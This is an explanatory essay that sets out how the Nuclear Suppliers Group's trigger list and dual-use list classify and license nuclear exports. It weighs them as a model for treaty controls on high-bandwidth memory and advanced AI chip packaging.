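# The Nuclear Suppliers Group's two lists as a model for controlling AI chip packaging

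## What is inside an AI chip package, and why compare it with nuclear exports?

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is a group of governments that have agreed on common guidelines for their nuclear exports. It is not a treaty body. The guidelines contain a trigger list of items made for nuclear use and a dual-use list of industrial goods that could also help make nuclear weapons.

No AI treaty exists, if the term means an agreement between states to limit or monitor the computing power that developers use for artificial intelligence. What does exist is a set of US export controls, which since December 2024 have covered some of the memory inside AI chips. Researchers have proposed treaties all the same, and they usually begin with chips, because the largest AI systems run on great numbers of them and few companies can make them. Any list of goods for such a treaty is therefore a design exercise.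 One place to look for candidates is advanced packaging, a late stage of chipmaking in which a manufacturer joins several dies so closely in one package that they work almost as one chip. (A die is a single piece of silicon circuitry, cut from the round wafer on which a factory makes many at once.)

### The parts

An AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 has a processor die and several stacks of memory side by side under one lid. The processor does the arithmetic and the memory supplies the data. Processors have sped up much faster than memory, and in 1994 William Wulf and Sally McKee named the resulting bottleneck the "memory wall". AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), a commentary in favour of tighter US controls, explains that AI processors often sit idle while they wait for data, so supplying data faster raises the output of the whole chip.

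Ordinary working memory, or DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), sits in separate chips on a circuit board and connects to the processor through narrow channels. A desktop memory module, for example, transfers data over 64 lines. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses the same kind of memory cell, but manufacturers stack the DRAM dies on a logic die that manages data traffic and connect them with vertical copper connections called through-silicon vias (TSVs). The stack sits next to the processor and exchanges data with it over 1,024 lines, or 2,048 in the newest generation. These lines run through the interposer, a layer beneath both the stack and the processor. Manufacturers number the generations of HBM and add an E for an enhanced version, so HBM3E comes between HBM3 and HBM4.

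Wang's *Export Controls and HBM* attributes about half of the cost of an H100 to its HBM and 40% to the processor die and packaging together.

### How manufacturers put it together

Manufacturing starts with the processor die. A foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, coats a wafer with light-sensitive material, and a lithography scanner projects the circuit pattern onto it. Etching tools cut the pattern into the layer below, deposition tools add a new film, a polishing machine flattens the surface, and the cycle repeats for dozens of layers. A prober then touches each die with fine contacts to find the faulty ones before a saw cuts the wafer apart. The same equipment makes processors for phones and laptops. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) cites an estimate made with colleagues that state-of-the-art AI chips are less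 than 1% of the chips that factories make on their most advanced processes.

Meanwhile, a memory company makes DRAM wafers with the same families of tools, then adds steps that ordinary memory seldom needs. An etcher bores holes a few micrometres wide into the silicon, deposition tools line them with insulation, and a plating tool fills them with copper. Because the holes don't go all the way through, the company fixes the wafer to a carrier and uses a grinder to remove silicon from the back until the ends of the copper can be reached. This thins the wafer from about three quarters of a millimetre to a few tens of micrometres, thinner than a human hair. A dicing tool then cuts the wafer into separate dies.

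The next machine is the bonder, which aligns dies and joins them. A thermocompression bonder picks up a memory die, lines it up over the one below, and presses it down with heat so that the tiny metal bumps between them fuse. In HBM3E it does this for eight or twelve memory dies per stack. SK hynix, a South Korean memory company, uses a variant in which the bonder only tacks the dies in place and an oven then melts all the bumps at once. A newer machine, the hybrid bonder, joins bare copper and oxide surfaces directly, without bumps, which makes the stack shorter. AI Frontiers expects it to be critical for future generations of HBM.

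Less of this is special to HBM than one might expect. Manufacturers grind and dice nearly every chip in a phone. Camera sensors contain TSVs, and packaging houses, which assemble and test chips for other companies, use thermocompression bonders on some processors for personal computers. Memory companies also stack DRAM dies and connect them with TSVs to make large server modules. HBM differs mainly in how many dies are in the stack, how thin they are and how many connections pass through them.

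The classic interposer is made from its own silicon wafer. It has no transistors, only layers of fine wiring on top and TSVs leading to the underside. A foundry makes it with lithography, etching, deposition, plating and polishing tools. Its wires are much coarser than those in the processor, so older scanners can print them. Wang points out that many of these machines, including etchers and lithography tools, are used for logic chips, HBM and advanced packaging. Restricting them to limit interposer production would therefore also restrict ordinary chipmaking.

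A bonder places the processor die and its HBM stacks side by side on the interposer. The packaging company fills the gaps with resin, grinds the back of the interposer to expose its vias, and cuts the wafer into units. It then mounts each unit on a substrate, a small laminated board that spaces the connections widely enough for a normal circuit board. The best-known version of this process is chip on wafer on substrate (CoWoS), which is named for the order of these steps and belongs to the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. Wang put TSMC's share of the world's annual CoWoS capacity at about 90% at the end of 2024.

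The company adds a lid and solder balls, and an automatic tester checks the finished package electrically. Mounting on a substrate and final testing are routine for any computer processor, but a mistake is more wasteful in an AI chip package because one bad joint can ruin a working processor and all the memory around it. Memory companies therefore test their stacks before selling them, and each stack leaves the factory as a complete product with a specification and a price.

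### Who makes the memory

Three companies make almost all of it: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. The table gives shares of revenue from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). One HBM column adds up to 101% because of rounding.

| Company | HBM, 2nd quarter 2025 | HBM, 2nd quarter 2026 | All DRAM, 2nd quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
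| SK hynix | 64% | 50% | 25% |
| Samsung | 15% | 33% | 38% |
| Micron | 21% | 18% | 24% |
| CXMT (China) | not listed | not listed | 10% |

The ranking of the three HBM makers is changing quickly. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (Kwon, 2026) reports an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter of 2026, with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. The order hardly matters for a treaty, because the suppliers are still the same three companies in the same two countries. AI Frontiers puts their combined share of HBM wafer output at 97%.

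If a fourth large HBM maker appears, it will probably be Chinese. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) already makes ordinary memory and had 9% of all DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). HBM has proved much harder for it. In late October, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reported, citing two unnamed people, that CXMT planned to start limited production of HBM3E within two months, with only 20% to 30% of the chips usable, compared with around 70% at SK hynix. One of them said the samples performed more like SK hynix's HBM3 in testing. A month later, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reported that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume.

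In February, AI Frontiers forecast about 7 million Chinese HBM dies in 2026, enough for some 600,000 AI chips. (The arithmetic works only if "dies" means whole stacks.) AI Frontiers called the figure highly uncertain, and given these reports, it looks too high at the end of the year. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, also ships AI chips with HBM of its own design and does not say who makes that memory, so estimates of China's market share are partly guesses.

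### Why a treaty might count memory stacks

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, repeats the usual case for regulating computing power. Large training runs need power-hungry sites that others can detect, governments can deny access to advanced chips, and the amount of computation is a number that one can write into a rule. These reasons don't settle where in the supply chain a treaty should count hardware. Finished AI processors are awkward to count because they go into servers and spread among data centres, cloud companies and resellers.

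HBM offers an earlier checkpoint, because one company makes the stack, another makes the processor, and the two are joined only at the bonding step. Until then each stack is a separate product that is sold and very often crosses a border. Bernstein's analysts based their estimate on public Korean export statistics by region, which separate the two companies' exports because Samsung packages its HBM in South Chungcheong province while SK hynix ships from North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi. The same statistics show that 22% of September's HBM exports went to Malaysia. Outsiders can therefore follow the trade in outline without anyone's cooperation, but they cannot count stacks this way, because the figures cover only value and weight. In September Samsung's exports were worth about four times as much per unit of weight as SK hynix's, which Bernstein took as a sign of a newer product mix rather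 than a fourfold difference in price. To count stacks, a treaty would need the makers' own shipping records.

Dividing the number of available stacks by the number each processor carries gives the maximum number of processors that can be built. Huawei's Ascend 910C carries eight stacks. AI Frontiers reports that Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks from Samsung before the US controls took effect, 7 million of them in the final month, and from this it derives a ceiling of about 1.6 million Ascend 910C chips. The ceiling applies however good or bad Huawei's processor factories are. The same number of stacks can support different amounts of computing, since chips differ in how many stacks they carry and in how much computing they do with them. A few AI accelerators, including designs from the American companies Cerebras and Groq, avoid the constraint by keeping their data in memory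 on the processor die.

Smugglers have also found that packaging can be undone. The US rules of December 2024 covered loose stacks but exempted HBM that was already part of a chip. According to AI Frontiers, several Taiwanese companies reportedly spent the following months attaching Samsung stacks loosely to very simple processors, so that buyers in China could remove the memory. The research firm SemiAnalysis judges that this trade has since stopped. A treaty that counted stacks before bonding would still have to define when a stack has become part of a chip.

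### Who has drawn the nuclear comparison

The comparison predates most of these controls on memory and was made with chips and training runs in mind. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) examined how states check one another's compliance with nuclear agreements and concluded that, after substantial preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying rules on large-scale AI training would be no worse than ones that nuclear arms control has managed. However, nuclear inspections designed around declared sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Belfield likens AI training to uranium enrichment because each depends on an input that is hard to produce and possible to regulate, and proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips only to countries that meet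 the safeguards of an international AI agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Belfield also notes that each of the NSG's dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three, which should make the chip trade easier to monitor. HBM also has no more than three manufacturers today, but if CXMT succeeded, that number would rise and Belfield's assumption that the few essential companies are all in allied countries would no longer hold for memory. Ansari accepts the IAEA as a model for the standard of proof and argues for hardware that reveals tampering over tamper-proof hardware, but finds that the on-chip mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. As of April 2026, Ansari placed the international proposals, including Belfield's, at the conceptual or early negotiation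 stage.

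## How does the trigger list decide what counts as a nuclear item?

The trigger list grew out of a phrase that the negotiators of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) left undefined. Article III.2 of the treaty, which has been in force since March 1970, restricts supplies to non-nuclear-weapon states, meaning all states except the five that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers. Members may supply these states with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing plutonium and enriched uranium, only if the material involved comes under safeguards, the IAEA's accounting and inspection to detect diversion. The treaty does not explain how to tell whether a pump or a tube, for example, is "especially designed or prepared" for these purposes.

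Fifteen supplier states met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 to settle what counted as a nuclear item. Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, chaired the meetings. According to the committee's history in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), the states also wanted "fair commercial competition". Without a shared interpretation, a government that read the treaty strictly would have lost orders to one that read it loosely. The IAEA published the Zangger Committee's list in September 1974. It became known as the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards.

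In May of that year India had exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India was not a member of the NPT. Seven governments (Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany) began meeting in London in 1975. France had not signed the treaty either, so the meetings included a major supplier with no obligations under Article III.2. Other governments soon joined, and on 21 September 1977 the group, which by then had fifteen members, adopted the *Guidelines for nuclear transfers adopted by the 15-nation Nuclear Suppliers' Group* (1977) in London. The IAEA published them in February 1978.

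The NSG was inactive from 1978 to 1991, according to its own history in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). In 1992 it added the dual-use list, and the original guidelines became Part 1. The NSG now has 48 participating governments. The Zangger Committee still exists, with 39 members and a trigger list that differs slightly from the NSG's. Neither list is binding under international law, and each government has to write the lists into its own export rules.

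### How the list is built

The IAEA published the current revision of Part 1, INFCIRC/254/Rev.15, on 21 April 2026. It consolidates the decisions of 2023, 2024 and 2025, according to a presentation by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026), though the only 2025 change listed there is to the dual-use list. The July 2023 text, *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2023), already contains the 2023 changes. It has 18 paragraphs of conditions and three annexes. Annex A lists the goods, Annex B describes them in detail, and Annex C sets levels of physical protection.

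Annex A starts with nuclear materials: uranium, thorium and plutonium. Purpose hardly matters here, because the isotopes identify the material. Annex A then names seven categories of equipment and other materials in a line or two each: reactors, non-nuclear materials for reactors, and plants for reprocessing, fuel fabrication, isotope separation, heavy water production and conversion. (Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. Isotope separation includes enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235.)

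Annex B breaks these categories into components. Its section on reactors defines a complete reactor and then lists ten kinds of component, including the vessel, control rods, coolant pumps and neutron detectors. It also draws a boundary around the items attached to the reactor vessel, the equipment that controls the power level, and the components that touch the primary coolant, the fluid that carries heat out of the core. Steam generators for the coolant circuit are on the list, but heat exchangers for the emergency cooling system are not. The exporting government may apply the rules to an item inside the boundary that the list doesn't name, which is why the group describes the trigger list as illustrative and the dual-use list as definitive.

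The entries don't all work the same way. These examples come from the July 2023 text:

| Item | What puts it on the list | Smallest amount covered |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | Its isotopes | More than 500 kg to one country in a calendar year |
| Primary coolant pump | What the maker designed or prepared it for | Any |
| Zirconium fuel cladding | What the maker designed or prepared it for | More than 10 kg |
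| Graphite | Purity, density and use in a reactor | More than 1 kg |
| Heavy water | Share of deuterium and use in a reactor | More than 200 kg of deuterium to one country in a calendar year |

Suppliers have rewritten Annex B many times as technology changed. They added detail on gas centrifuges in 1984, on reprocessing in 1985 and on gaseous diffusion in 1990, according to a working paper that the Zangger Committee submitted in March 2026, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book. The largest expansion, in 1994, added lists of equipment for several other enrichment methods. The NSG reviewed both of its lists between 2010 and 2013 and made 54 amendments. A standing Technical Experts Group now drafts new entries. It also discusses dropping items that have become too widely available to control, according to *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), a briefing from the Vienna Center for Disarmament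 and Non-Proliferation. Any change needs the consent of every participating government. Some governments adopt changes after each annual meeting and others wait for the IAEA's publication every three years, so two members can apply different versions of the same entry.

An exporter could also try to avoid the list by shipping an item in pieces. Under the first general note in Annex A, governments should not let the transfer of component parts defeat the controls, and should keep looking for a "workable definition" of such parts. The wording was the same in Nuclear Suppliers Group (2013), so ten years of revisions produced no shared definition. Technology directly associated with a listed item gets the same scrutiny as the item, as far as national law allows, unless it is already public or counts as basic research.

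### What "especially designed or prepared" adds

The entry for coolant pumps covers pumps "especially designed or prepared for circulating the primary coolant for nuclear reactors". It defines them by purpose and specifies no flow rate, pressure or temperature, so a reactor pump is covered even if it performs badly, while a refinery pump that moves just as much water is not. A minimum flow rate would have caught every pump above the threshold, including those in refineries and coal-fired power stations. It could also have become outdated as pumps improved, which the current wording avoids.

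Annex A defines "production", "use" and "technology" but not "especially designed or prepared", so the phrase has to be read in its ordinary sense. A company designs a pump for a reactor if it has a reactor in mind from the first drawings. It prepares one if it adapts an existing industrial model, for instance by fitting seals that keep radioactive coolant from leaking. Without "or prepared", a manufacturer could argue that a converted refinery pump was never designed for nuclear use.

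A customs officer cannot easily tell what a pump is for, but the explanatory note below the entry helps by describing what reactor pumps tend to look like. They "may include" elaborate seals, sealed motors and heavy rotating masses that keep the coolant moving if the power fails. These features are evidence of a pump's purpose, but a pump without them can still be on the list. Under the note, the entry also covers any pump certified to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code for Class 1 nuclear components, or to an equivalent standard. Certification is expensive and has little value outside a nuclear plant, so a manufacturer that obtains it has in effect documented the pump's purpose.

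Chemical composition helps identify fuel cladding, the tubes that hold reactor fuel. The note describes zirconium with typically less than one part of hafnium to 500 parts of zirconium. Hafnium absorbs neutrons, so a reactor needs it removed, while a chemical plant that buys zirconium for its corrosion resistance can usually leave it in. The most useful evidence for an inspector is a property like this, which an ordinary buyer has no reason to pay for.

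Graphite's properties don't show whether it is meant for a reactor, because makers of semiconductors and other industrial products also buy very pure graphite. The NSG therefore lists graphite purer than five parts per million of boron equivalent and denser than 1.50 grams per cubic centimetre only if the exporting government determines that it is for use in a reactor, so whether a block is on the list can depend on the customer. In the 2013 text, governments had this power only for graphite, but by 2023 they also had it for heavy water. The Zangger Committee made a similar change for heavy water in November 2025.

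A purpose test has a gap, since a government that wants a reactor or an enrichment plant can buy equipment that was not made for that use. The group says it created the dual-use list partly because of this problem. In the early 1990s, evidence emerged that an NPT member had bought unlisted industrial goods and used them to build trigger-list items. The group's account does not name the country, but the description fits Iraq. A few goods now appear on both lists, such as frequency changers, which supply electricity at controlled frequencies.

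### Who decides, and how an exporter can object

Each government classifies its own exporters' goods. The NSG takes no collective decisions on licence applications, so an exporter who disagrees with a classification has no international body to appeal to. Governments can consult one another about sensitive cases, but they need not classify the same pump the same way.

In the United Kingdom, the Export Control Joint Unit checks whether an item is on the trigger list and needs a licence. The Non-Proliferation Unit then checks the export against the NSG guidelines, according to the government's guidance *Exporting items on the 'Trigger List'*. The applicant describes the end use, names the end user, and breaks the goods down by country of origin. The *UK Export Control List* (2025) marks each trigger-list entry with a T and each nuclear dual-use entry with an N, so a company can see which regime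 applies once it has found the right entry. Finding that entry is the hard part, and a company that gets it wrong may commit a criminal offence by exporting controlled goods without the correct licence.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's leaflet *Nuclear Suppliers Group* describes how the United States divides nuclear export controls among three agencies. The NRC licenses nuclear equipment and material, the Department of Energy regulates transfers of nuclear technology, and the Department of Commerce handles dual-use goods. A company that disputes a classification would probably rely on design drawings, the original contract specification, certificates, and sales of the same model to non-nuclear customers. It may also have to settle which agency is responsible. Under the NRC's export rules, only a written interpretation by its general counsel binds the agency. Commerce issues formal classifications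 on request, and an exporter can appeal within the department.

### How the US definition releases parts

In the US, the NRC's rules for nuclear equipment keep the NSG's wording, "especially designed or prepared", which is easy to confuse with "specially designed". The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations use the second phrase for many of the goods the department controls, and since 2013 they have defined it in two steps.

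The first step is so broad that, on its own, it would control every screw in a listed machine. Under this step, a product is specially designed if its development gave it properties that are "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function in the control entry. Any part, component, accessory, attachment or software for use in or with a listed item also counts.

The next step releases many of those parts. Ordinary fasteners, washers, springs, wire and solder are released whatever their shape. So is a part with the same function and performance, and the same or equivalent form and fit, as one used in a product that is or was in production and is not on the control lists. A part is also released if it was developed with the knowledge that it would be used in both listed and unlisted products, or as a general-purpose part with no particular product in mind. For these last two releases,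 a company needs documents from the time of development, so that it can't invent a justification later. Finally, a part is released if the government has ruled, in a formal classification, that it belongs outside the controls.

If coolant pumps came under the Commerce definition, which they do not, a shaft seal that the manufacturer also fits to chemical plant pumps would be released from control, while a seal developed only for the reactor pump would stay controlled. None of these releases could apply to the complete pump, because they cover only parts, components, accessories, attachments and software. A packaging treaty that copied the Commerce definition would therefore release many spare parts for bonders but not the bonders themselves.

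The Commerce definition settles, for one country, the question about component parts that the NSG has left open. It gives an exporter something definite to prove, but the result depends on sales and records that another government may not be able to check.

### What listing an item triggers

A government may authorise the export of a trigger-list item to a non-nuclear-weapon state only after the buyer's government, not just the buying company, has given formal assurances. These must exclude any use that would result in a nuclear explosive device, so the buyer's government cannot defend a test as a peaceful nuclear explosion, as India did in 1974.

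The main condition concerns safeguards. Under the Zangger Committee's rules, a state outside the NPT needs safeguards on the goods it imports and on the nuclear material that passes through them. The NSG's early guidelines had a similar scope, so a country could run an imported reactor under inspection and its own plant without inspection. In 1992 the NSG made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply, so the recipient must have an agreement in force with the IAEA covering all nuclear material in its present and future peaceful activities. Non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT have already accepted this duty, so the condition mainly affects states outside the treaty. The NSG exempts contracts that predate the change and exports essential to the safe operation of an existing plant, and since 2008 it has allowed supplies to India's safeguarded civil facilities.

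The assurances also cover the loss of IAEA safeguards. If the recipient's agreement with the IAEA ends, it must conclude another one covering the supplied items and what it produced with them. If the IAEA can no longer apply safeguards, the supplier and recipient should work out their own verification, and a recipient that refuses should let the supplier take the goods back. Recipients must also protect nuclear material and facilities from theft and unauthorised use, at levels agreed with the supplier.

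Listing an item also restricts its resale. A recipient that passes the item on must obtain the same assurances from the next government. For enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water plants, and for material usable in weapons, it also needs the original supplier's consent. British officials ask the country of origin for consent even when a British company has made the item from imported trigger-list parts. The UK guidance advises most exporters to allow four months for an assurance and says that a small fraction take more than a year. These delays apply to rare, expensive equipment that customers order years ahead. For a product like HBM, which factories ship in the millions, governments would need to give one assurance for many deliveries. The guidance already lets officials reuse an earlier assurance.

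A buyer that meets every other condition can still be refused a licence. Since 1994 suppliers have also had to be satisfied that the export would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, even when the buyer has signed the right treaties. The group states that suppliers have refused listed items to few NPT members, and that almost all refusals have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. It gives no figures, and it can't count the companies that never applied because they expected a refusal.

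Enrichment and reprocessing plants get stricter treatment because they can produce material for weapons directly. The recipient must be an NPT member in full compliance, not be in serious breach of its safeguards agreement, follow the NSG guidelines, and report to the United Nations that it has effective export controls. It must also sign an agreement with the supplier and accept standards of physical protection and safety. In addition to full-scope safeguards, suppliers look for an Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access to information and sites, or in the meantime a regional accounting system approved by the IAEA.

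For an enrichment plant, the supplier should also seek a legally binding promise that the recipient will not produce uranium enriched above 20%. If the enrichment method was already working on a significant scale at the end of 2008, the supplier should avoid transferring the technology to design and manufacture the equipment, and should deliver the plant under conditions that let the recipient operate and maintain it but not replicate it.

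### Plants copied from supplied technology

A country that imports a reprocessing plant may also use the technology to build equipment for sale, and that new equipment never crossed the original supplier's border. Paragraph 9 covers exports of such equipment. Before the original sale, the recipient must promise that anyone who buys trigger-list items "derived from" the supplied plant, or made with the help of supplied equipment or technology, will give the same assurances as the first buyer. If the new items are enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water equipment of the same type as those supplied, the original supplier must also consent to their transfer.

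A note in Annex A defines "same type" broadly. Two plants are of the same type if their design, construction or operation uses the same or similar physical or chemical processes. A country that bought centrifuge technology could not escape the rule by changing the rotor's size or replacing the supplier's parts with its own. A plant that separated isotopes by a different process, such as lasers, would probably not be of the same type, though anything the country derived from the supplied technology would still need the ordinary assurances.

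Paragraph 9 covers exports, so a recipient can legally build a copy of a supplied plant for itself, but the copy is still subject to the conditions on the original. Full-scope safeguards apply to nuclear material anywhere in the country, including in a locally designed plant, and the promise to stay below 20% enrichment extends to any facility that incorporates supplied equipment or uses supplied technology.

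The guidelines do not explain how to prove that a plant derives from supplied technology. A shared process is easy to recognise, but it doesn't show where the engineers learned it. The rule also works only if a government approved the original transfer and obtained assurances for it. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and Pakistan built its enrichment programme on them. No government had authorised that transfer, so none had an assurance to enforce.

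## How does the dual-use list treat ordinary industrial equipment?

Iraq joined the NPT and let IAEA inspectors visit the nuclear sites it declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and they found a secret programme to enrich uranium. Iraqi engineers were separating isotopes with large electromagnets. They were also trying to build gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas in a thin tube called a rotor so fast that the heavier isotope collects near the wall. The engineers had bought much of what they needed from ordinary industry in Western Europe, including computer-controlled machine tools, very strong steel, and flow-forming machines, which squeeze metal into thin seamless tubes and also make car wheels. The trigger list's purpose test did not cover most of these goods.

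A 1990 NPT review conference gave the suppliers a further reason to act by recommending that governments coordinate their controls on goods that Article III.2 of the treaty does not mention, such as tritium, a form of hydrogen used in weapons, according to the group's history, published by the IAEA. The dual-use list that the NSG agreed on in Warsaw in 1992 had about 65 items, according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*. Iraq's purchases are recognisable in the table of contents of an early version, the IAEA's *Communications of 30 November 1995 Received from Certain Member States* (1996), which includes flow-forming machines, machine tools, high-strength steel and electromagnetic isotope separators.

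The Nuclear Suppliers Group last updated the list in July 2025, according to its website. The European Union revised its own list that November but still used the NSG text of July 2024, according to *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). Most updates change only a few entries. In October 2019, the group made five changes, according to the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019). For instance, it added an entry for the targets used to make tritium and deleted one for a type of heavy water column because the trigger list had expanded to cover it.

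### How an entry works

The 2019 text has 70 entries for goods in six categories: industrial equipment, materials, uranium enrichment equipment, heavy water equipment, test equipment for nuclear explosives, and components of nuclear explosives. A typical entry names a kind of product and sets technical parameters, and a product usually has to meet all of them to be covered. An entry without parameters covers every variety of the product. The list applies to second-hand goods as well as new ones.

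The NSG chose many of the parameters so that the common civilian version falls outside them. Where numbers alone could not do that, it added an exemption. These examples come from the 2019 text:

| Product | Listed if | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide laser | Average power above 500 W, more than 250 pulses a second, each shorter than 200 nanoseconds, at wavelengths of 9 to 11 micrometres | Industrial cutting and welding lasers, typically 1 to 5 kW |
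| Superconducting magnet | Field above 2 tesla, inner diameter above 300 mm, length more than twice that diameter, field uniform to better than 1% | Magnets exported as part of medical scanners |
| Induction furnace | Works above 850°C in vacuum or inert gas, coils up to 600 mm wide, power of 5 kW or more | Furnaces for semiconductor wafers |
| Milling machine | Positions a tool to better than 6 micrometres, or has five or more coordinated axes, or two or more rotary ones | Machines that can make only gears, crankshafts, cutting tools or extruder worms |

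The laser entry shows why the choice of parameter matters more than where the threshold is set. A factory's cutting laser may be ten times as powerful as the smallest listed laser, so a limit on power alone would have covered the lasers in thousands of metalworking shops. Pulse length distinguishes the two uses, because separating isotopes with light takes very short pulses, while cutting lasers run continuously or in longer pulses.

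For machine tools, the NSG also had to settle who measures accuracy and how. The entry refers to a 1988 international standard for testing it. A manufacturer may measure five machines of one model, average the results for each axis, and use those averages for the whole model if its government accepts them. Makers of unlisted machines that come close to the limit should confirm their figures every eighteen months. For milling and turning machines with a limit of 6 micrometres, "close" means a stated accuracy of 8 micrometres or better. Without these rules, two governments could test the same machine under different conditions and disagree on whether it is controlled.

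A listed part may also be shipped inside an unlisted machine. Under the list's general notes, governments should control the shipment if the part is the "principal element" of what the customer is buying and can feasibly be removed or put to another use. Officials weigh its quantity, its value and the know-how it contains. Like the trigger list, the notes don't define "component parts".

### One machine on two lists

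Frequency changers convert mains electricity, which alternates at 50 or 60 cycles a second (hertz), to another frequency. Factories use them to control the speed of motors. In the simplest type of synchronous motor, the shaft turns once per cycle, so a supply of 600 hertz gives 36,000 revolutions a minute. Small grinding spindles in machine shops and rotors in centrifuge plants both run at such speeds.

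The dual-use list covers a frequency changer that can drive a motor and has all of these characteristics:

- a multiphase output with a power of 40 volt-amperes or more
- an operating frequency of 600 hertz or more
- frequency control better than 0.2%

The power threshold is less than an old light bulb uses, because a rotor in a vacuum needs little power to keep spinning. Frequency control of 0.2% means that a supply set to 1,000 hertz strays by less than 2 hertz. A centrifuge needs this precision because its rotor must hold a steady speed, away from the speeds that would make it vibrate.

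A note in the same entry refers frequency changers "especially designed or prepared for the gas centrifuge process" to Part 1. The trigger list covers changers designed or prepared to supply the motors of centrifuges, as well as their parts and sub-assemblies. It has the same limits on frequency and stability but no minimum power. The difference between the lists is therefore almost entirely a question of what the manufacturer made the machine for. These hypothetical cases show how one design could end up in different places:

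| Frequency changer | Treatment |
|---|---|
| 1,000 Hz, 0.1% control, 2,000 volt-amperes, sold from a catalogue for grinding spindles | Dual-use list |
| The same circuit, built to order for a hall of centrifuges | Trigger list |
| The catalogue model, installed in a grinding machine | Dual-use list only if it would still meet the parameters once removed and is the principal element of the purchase |
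| The same hardware, with software that limits it to 500 Hz | The government decides, taking the software limit into account |
| A 400 Hz model for supplying parked aircraft | Neither list, though a catch-all control may apply |

If the manufacturer built the frequency changer for centrifuges, the sale comes under the trigger-list conditions, including full-scope safeguards, while the catalogue model needs an ordinary licence. A buyer who installs the catalogue model in a centrifuge hall has broken a promise, but the sale was still a dual-use sale. A dealer who adapts the model for centrifuges before reselling it has arguably "prepared" it, and the trigger list would then apply to the resale.

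Software complicates control further, because a manufacturer can sell the same hardware at several speeds and unlock the faster ones for a fee. The 2019 text therefore also lists software and encryption keys specially designed to raise an unlisted frequency changer to the listed performance. An exporter who sends a slow changer and later emails an unlocking key needs a licence for the key.

### What a licensing officer has to check

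Suppose a manufacturer wants to export twenty of the 1,000-hertz changers to a company that says it runs a grinding shop. The officer starts from the "basic principle" in Part 2. Governments should not approve a listed export for use in a nuclear explosive activity in a non-nuclear-weapon state, or in a nuclear plant there that is outside IAEA safeguards. They should also refuse if the sale would be contrary to the aim of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, or if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to such uses or to nuclear terrorism, though the guidelines do not define "unacceptable".

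The dual-use principle is narrower than the rule for trigger-list items. A country without full-scope safeguards can still buy a listed machine tool for a car factory, though the licensing officer counts the lack of safeguards against it when weighing the risk.

Part 2 gives nine factors for a licensing officer to consider. Several concern the country: which non-proliferation treaties it has joined, whether it has a safeguards agreement, whether it has nuclear plants not subject to inspection, and whether its policies and conduct support non-proliferation. Others concern the buyer, such as past secret or illegal purchases, earlier refusals, and earlier diversions. The officer also considers whether the goods suit the stated use and whether that use suits the buyer. For example, a grinding shop with four spindles has no obvious need for twenty frequency changers. Any link to an enrichment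 or reprocessing plant is also a factor.

The 1996 text had seven factors. The group later added the risk of nuclear terrorism and the risk that weak export controls in the buyer's country will allow the goods, or copies of them, to be passed on. It made effective export controls a factor for dual-use goods in 2005, according to the IAEA. The guidelines assign no weights to the nine factors, so two careful officers can disagree about the same sale.

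Before approving the export, the government should obtain a statement from the end user of what it will do with the goods and where, and an explicit assurance that neither the goods nor any replica of them will be used in a nuclear explosive or an unsafeguarded nuclear plant. One document can cover both. The mention of replicas matters for a machine that a competent engineer could take apart and copy. The guidelines don't specify who signs the assurance, whereas for a trigger-list item it must come from the buyer's government. They also don't require anyone to visit the address, so a government that wants to check has to arrange it under its own law.

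If the buyer's country does not follow the NSG guidelines, the exporting government should also obtain a promise that nobody will pass the goods, or replicas of them, to a third country without the exporting government's consent. Sales to a country that follows the guidelines don't require this promise, because its own officials are supposed to review any later export under the same rules. This assumes that they review exports as well as the original exporting government would.

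An approval to export a machine also covers the minimum technology the buyer needs to install, operate, maintain and repair it. Since 2019 it has included the minimum software needed for those purposes, except source code. Fixes for software defects need no further licence unless they improve the machine's performance. This avoids repeated applications for routine servicing.

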